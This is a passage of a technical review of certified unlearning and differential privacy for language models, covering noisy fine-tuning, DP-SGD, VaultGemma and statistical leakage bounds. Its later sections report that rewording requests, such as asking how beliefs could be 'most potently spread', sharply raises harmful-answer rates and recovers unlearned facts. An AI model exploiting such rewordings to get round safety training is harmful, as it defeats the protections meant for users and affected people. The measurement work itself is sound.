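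Regularization changes this calculation because it multiplies the parameters by 1 − γλ at every step. The initial gap shrinks exponentially, and so does the noise from earlier steps. For γλ between ½ and 1, the theorem requires

σ² = 72 · γλ · log(1/δ) / ε² · (C₀(1 − γλ)^T + C₁/λ)²

But what the model has learned shrinks at the same rate. In one setting that Koloskova and colleagues used on a network with 20,000 parameters, C₀ was 20 and each step halved the parameter values. After the 11 noisy steps, what remained of the original parameters had a length of at most 0.01, the gradients' contribution had a length of at most 0.2, and the noise had a length of about 42.

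The noisy steps in effect produce a new starting point for training. The model becomes useful again only in a second phase of ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data, without noise or clipping. The certificate still holds after this phase because the fine-tuning doesn't use the forget set.

### Results on small networks

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method with ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a random 10% of the data as the forget set. They used a network with 4,000 parameters on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the one with 20,000 on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories. On CIFAR-10, they counted the passes over the data that each approach needed to reach a given accuracy:

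| Target accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

A larger test used ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on public photographs, with its weights frozen and only a small three-layer network trained on top. The certificate still covers the whole model because the frozen part was not trained on the private data. The unlearned model reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10% sooner than the retrained one. On the harder CIFAR-100, it needed 32 passes to reach 60%, compared with 34 for retraining.

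However, the noise levels listed in the study's appendix look too low for the stated ε. One MNIST setting uses a single noisy step with C₀ = 0.01 and γC₁ = 0.01, so the noise has to hide a gap of about 0.04. By an exact calculation for a single Gaussian step, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ require σ to be at least about 0.15, but the listed value is 0.028. With that little noise, the guarantee holds only for ε ≈ 6.6, and a test with 1% false positives could catch up to 18% of edited models instead of 2.7%. Other rows show the same pattern, while the output perturbation baseline uses the full amount of noise. Unless the listed values leave out a scaling factor, the certificates are weaker than stated and the comparison favours noisy fine-tuning.

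Noisy fine-tuning works less well on larger networks. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied it to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and didn't recover in 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They also prove that, for given clipping limits and learning rate, this style of proof requires a fixed minimum of noise per step, however many steps the operator takes, though a different proof might require less.

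Dolgova and Stich also give a reason to doubt that such a method can be both accurate and much faster than retraining. The proof holds for any two starting points, including an untrained model with random parameters. So if the procedure turns the old model into a good one in T steps, the certificate implies that it also turns a random model into a similarly good one in T steps. That would be training from scratch, so T can't be much smaller than the time retraining needs. By this argument, the time saved on CIFAR-10 can hardly come from knowledge that survived in the old model, unless the true ε was larger than stated.

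Their remedy splits the parameters into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time, so that training is less likely to collapse. It also replaces the worst-case distance 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the old and retrained models. When they deleted one of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, the procedure reached 83.4% accuracy in 0.85 minutes, compared with 86.1% in 46 minutes for retraining.

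The certificate now depends on the estimate, which came from ten pairs of training runs, with and without the deleted data. Ten pairs are enough to conclude with 95% confidence only that at least about 74% of such pairs would be no farther apart than the largest distance observed, which is much weaker than the one-in-100,000 failure probability that δ suggests. For a large language model, ten pairs of runs would also take far more compute than retraining once, although an operator could reuse the estimate for similar deletions.

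### Less noise for the same certificate

Much of the noise in certified methods comes from borrowing the mathematics of differential privacy, which has to hide any record in any possible dataset. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, observe that unlearning has an easier job. The edited and the reference model share the same retain set, so only the deleted records need hiding. They define the retain sensitivity of a computation f at a retain set R as

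max ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖, over all sets Z of at most m records

and prove that Gaussian noise scaled to this quantity is enough for (ε, δ)-unlearning.

Suppose a hospital publishes the median age of its patients, and ages can range from 0 to 110. Differential privacy needs enough noise to cover the worst possible dataset, where half the patients are newborns, half are 110, and one extra record can shift the median by 55 years. An unlearning certificate only has to cover the data the hospital retains. If the three patients in the middle of that data are 61, 62 and 63, one extra record can shift the median by at most half a year, so the certificate needs 110 times less noise.

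The amount of noise may depend on the retained records but not on the deleted ones, because the noise level could otherwise reveal them. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026), however, tailors the noise to each deletion request. Heinzler and colleagues describe the resulting guarantee as weaker than the standard one, since the reference procedure then also depends on the forget set.

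Heinzler and colleagues used retain sensitivity to reduce the noise in the methods of Neel and of Sekhari, but both methods still need a convex loss. For models without one, someone would have to find the largest change that any possible deleted record could have caused. Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to compute such quantities efficiently, even for the standard problems they study.

### What no method can achieve

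Computing retain sensitivity requires access to the whole retain set. Many popular edits for language models, including gradient ascent on the forget set, use little or none of it. Radić and colleagues prove that unlearning that uses only the forget set can't always be certified.

The argument works even for a very simple learner. Suppose a program stores the lowest blood value at which any patient was ill. In one dataset the ill patients have values of 5, 6 and 90, and in another they have 5, 89 and 90. Both datasets produce the same model, the number 5. If the patient with value 5 asks for deletion, retraining would give 6 in the first case and 89 in the second. But a forget-only procedure receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it has to produce the same distribution of outputs, which can't be close to both 6 and 89.

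With N such datasets, a single distribution has to assign some probability to N separate outcomes, and these probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so ε must be at least about log N. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier, Radić and colleagues show that no finite ε works for all datasets and requests if the procedure has to remain useful.

This theorem rules out a certificate for gradient ascent that ignores how the model was trained and what it stores. It doesn't prove that gradient ascent fails on any particular language model, because a learner can avoid the result by storing more about its data than its task requires, and large language models memorize a good deal.

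An operator that no longer has the retained data could use similar data in its place. Basaran and colleagues use the statistical distance between the two datasets to calculate how much extra noise this requires. In practice, the operator has to estimate this distance, so the certificate depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

The other limit concerns accuracy. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, ask how close to the best possible model any (ε, δ)-unlearning procedure can get, however much computing power and storage it uses. For a model with d parameters, the smallest achievable excess loss is, up to constant factors and one that depends on the shape of the loss:

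1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d + 2))

The first term comes from having only n records, and the second is the accuracy lost by deleting m of them. Retraining from scratch achieves the same expression without the exponential factor. With a billion parameters and ε = 1, that factor differs from 1 by two billionths. Halving the second term would take an ε of about 350 million, which is too large to protect anyone. At any meaningful ε, certified unlearning for such losses can't be noticeably more accurate than retraining, though it can still be faster. For a single letter out of 10,000, the second term is also tiny compared with the first, so the limit matters mainly for large requests.

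### Certificates for language models

No published work appears to give an (ε, δ)-certificate for an edit to all the parameters of a language model, even a small one. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, describe formal guarantees for language models without exact retraining as an open problem. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) states that the existing guarantees do not transfer to language models when training changes all the parameters.

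Wei and colleagues tested Langevin unlearning, a noisy method with a certificate for simpler models, on language models. It balanced privacy and usefulness better than methods without noise, but the certificate's assumptions don't hold for language models, so this is only an empirical result. Their main finding was that when the forget set contained rare personal details, such as an unusual telephone area code, leakage was in most cases at least 20% higher than for randomly chosen records. A certificate would be valuable here because it has to hold for every forget set, including one that contains a highly unusual patient's records.

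*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives a different kind of guarantee, for a method that predicts what a model would have done without certain records, for example how probable a given answer would have been. With high probability, the prediction is off by at most a constant multiple of a chosen error. The proof assumes stability, which means roughly that the model's output responds smoothly when the weight of each training record changes. Gunn checked this assumption in a small set of experiments on microgpt, a minimal GPT-style model.

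The method multiplies the compute needed for training and prediction, and the storage required, by roughly one over the square of the error. An error of 0.01 would mean a factor of about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method also predicts a retrained model's answers without producing that model, so the stored parameters still contain the deleted records. The hospital could use it to answer prompts, but not to release a model that the insurer may inspect.

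The most plausible way to get a real certificate is to let the private data affect only a small part of the model, as Koloskova and colleagues did with ResNet-18. A hospital could freeze a public base model and train only LoRA adapters on its letters. A typical set of adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 4 million parameters. Output perturbation at ε = 1 would still add noise with a norm about 20,000 times that of the clipped adapters. As with S³T, the guarantee would not cover the base model's training data.

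## Differentially private training as an advance limit on leakage

The certificates above cover deletions made after training, when the operator no longer knows how far each record has moved the model. Differential privacy limits that movement during training. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the models it produces from any two datasets that differ in one record satisfy the inequalities that define (ε, δ)-unlearning. Because there is no deletion procedure, the probabilities are taken only over the random choices in training.

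### Noise in every step

The usual method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, write it as a loop. For the hospital's letters, each step would go like this:

1. The program draws a random batch of B letters.
2. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each letter, whereas ordinary training needs only the average.
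3. It clips every gradient to length C, replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, and divides by B.
5. It changes the parameters by the result times the learning rate.

Clipping limits the change that Anna Keller's letter can make to the sum to at most C, whatever the letter contains, and the noise hides a change of that size. The proof does not require a convex loss, so it applies to language models.

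Clipping gradients without adding noise is not enough to prevent leakage. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data and tried to extract them. With clipping but no noise, Llama 3.2 1B leaked every one that occurred 50 times. Gemma 3 1B leaked more with clipping (83%) than without it (62%).

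Each training step can leak some information about a record, and a program called an accountant computes a bound on the total. It calculates a single ε, for a chosen δ, from σ, the number of steps and the chance that a record lands in a batch. Random batches lower ε because an observer doesn't know which steps used Keller's letter. In practice, operators often choose ε first. In *LLM-CEG* (2026), for example, a software library then sets σ to meet that target.

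DP-SGD needs very large batches. The noise added to the sum of the gradients is the same size for 500 texts as for 500,000, so dividing by a larger batch size B leaves less noise in the average. With a billion parameters and σ = 0.61, the noise on the average gradient has length 39 · C for a batch of 500 and 0.04 · C for a batch of 518,000, while the average gradient is never longer than C. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) reports that the usual rules for dividing compute between model size and training are far from optimal for private training, and that better choices reduce the compute needed by a factor of 5 to 100. These results suggest training a much smaller model with much larger batches.

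Separate gradients also take up memory. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, note that the extra memory can grow with the square of the text length even with the best existing methods. They instead use a randomized method to estimate the gradients' norms, which matched the usual quality on Llama 3.2 1B with less memory and compute.

### Why a deletion then needs no edit

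Suppose the hospital trained its model with differential privacy at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and Keller asks it to erase her letter. Training without the letter would have produced nearly the same distribution of models, so the existing model already satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning for that letter. Heinzler and colleagues call this passive unlearning. Because the hospital releases no second model, nobody can compare the versions before and after erasure, as they could even with exact deletion.

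At ε = 2, an observer's odds that a particular letter was in the training data can rise by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4, ignoring δ. An insurer who starts out 10% sure the letter was included could end up at most about 45% sure.

As with the certificates, the limit holds even if the insurer has every parameter. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) treats this as a drawback for operators who show users only the model's answers, because they make sacrifices for protection against a stronger adversary than they face.

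### One letter or one patient

Everything above concerns one record, and for language models a record is usually one sequence of tokens. A patient with a chronic illness may have ten letters. By a rule called group privacy, a procedure that is (ε, δ)-private for one record protects k records with kε in place of ε and

δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

in place of δ. For ten letters at ε = 2, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and a δ of 10⁻⁵ grows to more than 1. The bound then rules out nothing.

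Chua and colleagues point out that tighter group bounds exist for DP-SGD, but these can't protect the patient either. If we treat the whole training run as a single release with Gaussian noise, a common approximation, a test with 1% false positives detects one letter at most 3.4% of the time, but the limit rises to 99.6% for ten letters.

The operator can instead make the person the unit of protection. One way is to cap each person at k records and add enough noise to protect all k together. Another is to sample people rather than records at each training step, average the gradients of each person's records and clip that average. Chua and colleagues tried both on emails from Enron, where the median sender had two records and the most prolific had 5,049. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better.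 With a cap of ten emails per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without noise, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1.

Even then, the guarantee covers only the records that the operator assigns to a person. In the Enron data the unit is the sender, so somebody whom colleagues discuss in 50 emails has no protection for those emails. Likewise, the letter that mentions Keller's medication belongs to her husband's unit, so her guarantee does not cover it.

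### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, which Google published in September 2025, still appears to be the largest openly released language model trained entirely with differential privacy. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) used it as the example of differential privacy at production scale.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on the 13 trillion tokens used for Gemma 2. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences per step. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 · 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens.

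Sequences don't correspond one-to-one with documents, because the training software packed short documents together and split long ones. It could also include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate unit. For seven copies, group privacy gives a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but in general can supply one that occurs in many.

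To test for memorization, Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million randomly chosen training passages and compared its output with the next 50. It found no exact or near-exact matches, while every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy produced some. But most of these passages probably occur only once or a few times in the training data.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, and models sometimes complete text they weren't trained on, so not every match is memorization.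 But one completion was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string that a model can hardly guess. Such memorization is consistent with the guarantee, which is very weak for text that occurs in five sequences.

The privacy costs a good deal of ability. The table gives scores in percent on tests of everyday inference (HellaSwag), school science (ARC-Easy) and general knowledge (TriviaQA):

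| Model | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 39.1 | 51.8 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | 61.0 | 71.3 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 | 47.9 | 51.1 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on general knowledge, as expected when training learns almost nothing from any single sequence. Such a model still generates claims about things it failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of those by Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same mixture of data.

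### Private fine-tuning of larger models

The known examples above a billion parameters are fine-tuned models. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has internally fine-tuned models with several billion parameters using differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned adapters for the six-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with 512-token sequences as the unit of privacy. Some articles covered AI products that didn't exist when GPT-J was trained. The share of correct claims about these products was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With differential privacy, it was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so the model apparently learned nothing useful about them at the stricter setting.

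In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues found that GPT-2 learned none of the invented facts in its training data at ε ≤ 13, even when a fact occurred 900 times over the whole training run. A hospital wants its model not to learn Keller's diagnosis, but it does want the model to learn the treatment of a rare disease that only three of its patients have had.

Noor and colleagues found that differentially private training gave strong protection in practice. They fine-tuned adapters for four models with one to two billion parameters, using 800 planted addresses and phone numbers. Without clipping or noise, Gemma 2 2B revealed 88% of those that occurred ten times. At ε = 5, none of 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded on any model, even for items that occurred 50 times, and sampling ten answers per item didn't help. The group privacy bound for 50 copies is a factor of e²⁵⁰, which is too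 large to guarantee this protection, so the result covers only the attacks they tried. The noise also lowered Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on a three-way test of logical inference from 79% to 47%, where guessing gives 33%.

### DP2Unlearning

In *DP2Unlearning*, Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this loss by using the private model only as a starting point. The operator first trains a base model on all the data with differential privacy and keeps it permanently. It then fine-tunes a copy on the same data without differential privacy, which restores the quality, and deploys that copy. When Keller asks for deletion, the operator discards the deployed copy and fine-tunes a new copy of the base model on the retain set, again without differential privacy.

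The new model can depend on Keller's letter only through the base model. A differential privacy guarantee still holds after any later processing that doesn't use the protected record, so the base model's ε for her letter also applies to the new model. The guarantee compares the new model with a reference model that goes through both stages of training without the letter.

But DP2Unlearning's ε doesn't limit what the model can leak before a deletion request, because the operator fine-tuned that model on Keller's letter without differential privacy. After her request, ε limits what the model can leak about her letter, but not about the retained letters.

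Al Mahmud and colleagues tested the method on TOFU. For Phi-1.5B, a deletion took 17 minutes, compared with 33 for fine-tuning the original model again on the retain set. For Llama 2 7B, it took 45 minutes instead of 96. These times exclude preparation (the first two stages), which took 91 minutes for Phi-1.5B with DP-SGD, compared with 34 for ordinary fine-tuning. The method therefore saves time overall only from the fourth deletion request on.

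One study lacked the resources to use DP-SGD on Llama 2, so it randomly replaced words in the training text, mostly noun phrases, with similar ones. The privacy losses from the replacements add up, so if ε = 1 for each phrase, a letter with 30 replaced phrases has a total ε of 30. The remaining words reach the model unchanged, so the privacy guarantee doesn't cover them.

It is also doubtful that the saving comes from the private base model. Phi scored 0.45 before any training on TOFU and 0.42 after the private training, on a measure of how closely its answers match the correct ones. Phi had apparently learned little from the private training, and the deletion was faster mainly because it used five passes over the data instead of ten. Five passes starting from the original Phi might have worked as well, and the deletion would then have been exact.

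The privacy guarantee covers a single question-and-answer pair, but the test deletes whole authors, and TOFU has 20 pairs per author. Even at ε = 1, deleting one author raises the factor in the privacy bound to e²⁰, or about 485 million. A statistical test found no significant difference between the unlearned and retrained models, but the formal guarantee is too weak to meaningfully limit leakage about a whole author.

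### Why the guarantee can't come later

An operator can't add differential privacy to a model after training, because clipping and noise have to act when a record changes the parameters. Adding enough noise to the finished model would hide the record's influence, but it would also make a large model useless.

Sinha and colleagues warn that differentially private fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, because the model retains whatever it memorized before fine-tuning. Differentially private pretraining also doesn't protect data used in later fine-tuning. VaultGemma was pretrained with differential privacy, but when Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without differential privacy, it revealed 46% of the addresses and phone numbers that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data.

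A hospital that wants differential privacy to cover both pretraining and fine-tuning could fine-tune VaultGemma with DP-SGD. Noor and colleagues tried this at ε = 5 and extracted nothing. But the model's accuracy at sorting news articles into four topics fell from 89% to 48%, and it scored 32% on a test of logical inference, no better than guessing.

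## Confidence bounds from sampling a model's answers

Certificates and differential privacy require control over training or editing. A hospital that used NPO or another edit without a proof can still ask the finished model about Anna Keller and count how often the answer contains her diagnosis. Scholten and colleagues turn such counts into guarantees. Their method needs only the model's answers, so it works with any unlearning method and any size of model:

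1. The hospital fixes a prompt, such as "What is Anna Keller being treated for?", and the decoding settings.
2. It samples n answers.
3. A leakage detector scores each answer from 0 (reveals nothing) to 1 (reveals everything).
4. From the n scores, the hospital computes an upper limit on leakage that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.

The limit covers a person who sends this prompt once under these settings. If many hospitals ran the test with α = 5%, at most about one in 20 would get a limit that is too low.

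### Counting leaks

Suppose the detector only answers yes or no. Each answer then leaks with the same unknown probability p, and the number of leaks among n answers follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the observed count. If s answers leaked, the bound u is the solution of

Σ C(n, k) · uᵏ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α, summed over k = 0, …, s

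The left side is the probability of seeing s leaks or fewer if the true leak probability were u, and it falls as u rises. The bound is therefore too low only when the sample contains so few leaks that the probability of a count that low was below α. This happens in less than a fraction α of tests. The argument uses no approximation, so it holds for small samples too.

If no answer leaked, only the term (1 − u)ⁿ remains, and

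u = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 1,024 clean answers and α = 5%, the upper bound on p is 0.29%. One leak raises it to 0.46%, ten leaks to 1.65% and 31 leaks to 4.1%. A clean test doesn't show that p is zero, because a model that reveals Keller's diagnosis in one answer out of 1,000 would still produce 1,024 clean answers 36% of the time.

### Grading leaks

An answer can also reveal part of a secret, for instance that Keller sees a specialist in infectious diseases. For graded scores, Scholten and colleagues use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. Let F(x) be the probability that an answer scores at most x, and Fₙ(x) the share of the n sampled answers that do. The inequality limits how far the sample can flatter the model at any threshold:

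Pr[Fₙ(x) − F(x) > ε for some x] ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right side equal to α and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − α, the following then holds for every threshold x at once:

Pr[score > x] ≤ (share of sampled answers that scored above x) + ε

With 1,024 answers and α = 5%, ε is 3.8%, so even if every sampled answer scores zero, the bound can't rule out that 3.8% of the model's answers reveal everything. This is 13 times the yes-or-no bound of 0.29%, which the hospital would need about 176,000 answers to match. The margin is so wide because it covers all thresholds and is the same size at each, even though counts of rare events vary much less than counts of common ones.

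A hospital can usually avoid this problem by deciding before the test which score counts as a leak. Each graded score then becomes a yes or a no, so the Clopper-Pearson bound applies. Even with ten thresholds chosen in advance, the bound for each would be only 0.52% after a test that found no leaks.

The same inequality also limits the mean score to at most ε above the sample mean (up to a small rounding term). The spread of scores matters too, because a mean of 1% fits both a model that gives a faint hint in every answer and a model that reveals everything in one answer out of 100. To bound the standard deviation, Scholten and colleagues divide the range of scores into intervals and assume the least favourable position within each. For quick comparisons during development, they suggest using the sample mean plus two standard deviations, which has no guarantee.

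### Testing hundreds of prompts

The largest forget set in TOFU has 400 questions. If each of 400 bounds is correct with probability 95%, as many as 20 of them may be wrong on average, and nobody knows which. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the hospital can use the union bound, also known as the Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, so each prompt gets α = 5%/400 = 0.0125%. The limit for a prompt with 1,024 clean answers then rises to

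1 − 0.000125^(1/1024) = 0.87%

The graded margin grows from 3.8% to 6.6%. The limits depend on the number of prompts only through its logarithm, so 4,000 prompts would raise the yes-or-no limit to 1.10%. Tripling the number of answers per prompt would bring the yes-or-no limit for 400 prompts back to 0.29%. Sampling takes the most computation, and the 400 prompts already require 409,600 answers.

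Published certificates don't always include this correction. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports Clopper-Pearson bounds for a defence against harmful prompts, based on a million samples for each of 50 prompts. The sampling took about two weeks on eight processors. The 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately, but the same samples could have given joint confidence across all 50 prompts with somewhat looser bounds.

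A correction is also necessary when someone tests several candidates and keeps the best. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) divides the permitted error by the number of candidate instructions for a safety filter before choosing among them. A hospital that unlearns with ten different settings and publishes the lowest of the ten bounds would likewise have to divide its permitted error by ten.

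### Results on Harry Potter and TOFU

Scholten and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had edited to forget the Harry Potter books. The detector searched each answer for a keyword from the correct answer. Under greedy decoding the model appeared to have forgotten the books, but on 38% of the questions the upper bound on leakage was above 10%. The bound's margin alone can't explain this, because with 1,024 answers and the study's 99% confidence, a bound above 10% requires about 80 answers that contain the keyword.

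In the TOFU experiment, the researchers made Phi-1.5 unlearn information about authors and sampled 1,024 answers to a single question. Pairs of methods with identical scores under greedy decoding had very different score distributions when sampled. For gradient ascent, the average score over sampled answers matched the greedy score across the benchmark, but individual answers varied considerably. For NPO, the graded bound showed a substantial risk of high scores that the greedy answer did not reveal.

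Greedy tests also miss rare outputs in models that have not undergone unlearning. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests, but when sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

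These bounds measure what a model reveals, not how it differs from a retrained model. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked models about a BBC article on a Polish bus line that had changed its number from 666 to 669. A model retrained without the article also produced 669 in one of 64 answers, presumably by guessing. A high bound on Keller's prompt therefore gives the hospital reason to worry about disclosure but doesn't prove that the deletion failed.

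### A remedy that makes answers less varied

Scholten and colleagues propose to reduce leakage by making the model more certain of its answers about forgotten material. They measure uncertainty as entropy. If the model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities q₁, q₂, …, the entropy is −Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ, which is zero when one token has all the probability. Their training loss is

unlearning loss + λ_f · (entropy on the forget set) + λ_r · (entropy on the retain set)

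A positive λ_f pushes the model towards a single answer on forgotten topics, and a small negative λ_r keeps its other answers varied. The software also switches to greedy decoding whenever the model's average confidence in its most probable tokens exceeds 90%.

Adding the remedy to NPO removed most of the spread in leakage scores on TOFU, and answers to unrelated questions stayed varied. Raising λ_f from 0 to 1 lowered a general score of model quality from 0.503 to 0.492 when the forget set contained 10% of the authors, and from 0.503 to 0.469 when it contained 5%.

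Reisizadeh and colleagues object that the remedy only makes the model more deterministic. They argue that successful unlearning should keep the answers varied without ever producing the sensitive tokens. The TOFU results partly support this objection, since the greedy score hardly changed (0.22 for NPO and 0.20 with the remedy) and the gain came mostly from removing variation around it. This is still an improvement for a patient whose diagnosis no longer appears in sampled answers. But the remedy suppresses the information without removing it, and it works only if the one remaining answer is harmless.

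### When the leakage detector makes mistakes

All these bounds assume that the detector is right. On TOFU, Scholten and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which takes the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and divides its length by the length of the texts. If the reference answer is "Anna Keller has HIV", the false answer "Anna Keller has asthma" scores 0.75, while "She takes Biktarvy" scores 0 even though Biktarvy is an HIV drug. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) documents the same two errors on TOFU, and *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) points out that a long answer can contain a private email address and still get a low score. The graded bounds on TOFU therefore limit similarity to a reference sentence rather than leakage. In the DP2Unlearning experiments, Phi scored higher than 0.22 on a similar measure before any training on TOFU, so such a score need not mean that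 anything leaked.

A language model that acts as a judge usually does better than ROUGE-L. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) compared both methods with human judgments on 360 queries and found that ROUGE-L agreed with them poorly, while a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed almost perfectly. The remaining disagreement still matters when the target is a leak rate below 1%.

If the hospital knows how often the detector errs, it can correct for this. Let t be the share of real leaks that the detector catches and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If the model leaks with probability p, the detector flags an answer with probability

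f + (t − f) · p

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, base a statistical test on this equation. People label a small set of answers to estimate t and f, and the judge labels a much larger set. To certify that p is below a limit a, the share of flagged answers has to be below f + (t − f) · a by a margin that covers the uncertainty in all three estimates. At 95% confidence, the margin is

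1.645 · √( r(1 − r)/n + a² · t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − a)² · f(1 − f)/n₀ )

Here r is f + (t − f) · a, n is the number of answers the judge labelled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of leaking and harmless answers that people labelled.

Suppose the hospital wants to certify a leak rate below 1%. When tested on 100 leaking and 1,000 harmless answers that people had checked, its judge caught 90% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless answers. With 10,000 new answers, r is 1.89% and the margin is 0.56%, so the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 1.33% of them. A model that never leaks would probably pass, since the judge would flag about 1% of its answers. A model that leaks in 0.5% of answers would probably fail, even though its leak rate is below 1%. With only 300 checked harmless answers, the threshold drops to 0.93%, and even a model that never leaks would usually fail.

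The test is also less exact than the Clopper-Pearson bound because it relies on a normal approximation. Its stated error rate has an extra term that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be less precise for rare failures, which are the kind a leakage guarantee concerns. Their simulations used a failure limit of 25%.

A simpler calculation avoids the approximation. False alarms can only raise the share of flagged answers, so p is at most that share divided by t. Suppose the judge flags none of 1,024 answers about Keller and catches 190 of 200 leaking answers that doctors wrote as a test. Splitting the 5% error equally between two Clopper-Pearson bounds gives a flagged share of at most 0.36% and a t of at least 91%. The leak probability is then at most 0.36%/0.91 = 0.40%, compared with 0.29% for a perfect detector.

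Both corrections assume that the labelled answers resemble the model's own. This is doubtful after unlearning, because an edit that suppresses the usual wording of a secret may leave mainly unusual wordings, which a judge is more likely to miss. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) provides a certificate for a judge's error rate, but the certificate holds only while the model under test keeps the same parameters, system prompt, decoding procedure and distribution of prompts. Unlearning changes the parameters, so a hospital that certified its judge on the original model would have to certify it again on the edited one.

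### Other ways to ask the question

Each bound covers one exact prompt, and a slightly different prompt can be far more likely to produce a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the model being tested, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each. For Phi-4, a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated probability of about one in a million. When the request asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate rose to 19%.

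Unlearned models have the same weakness. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* reports that 77–87% of the models edited with gradient ascent, NPO and a related method retained facts they were meant to forget when the test used wordings absent from the unlearning data. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares types of paraphrase after unlearning by a variant of NPO. In 68% of comparisons, rewordings with a modal verb such as "could" made the correct answer more probable than other types did.

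The hospital can add rewordings to its list and adjust the limit for the larger number of prompts. With 25 wordings for each of 400 questions, the limit after a clean test would be 1.18% per prompt, but the test would require more than ten million answers. The limit would also apply only to the wordings on the list.

The hospital could instead draw prompts at random from a distribution, such as the questions its staff ask. If it draws 1,024 prompts, samples one answer to each and finds no leak, the same formula gives an upper bound of 0.29% on the average leak rate across that distribution. But this is only a marginal guarantee, so the few prompts that leak could all be about Anna Keller.

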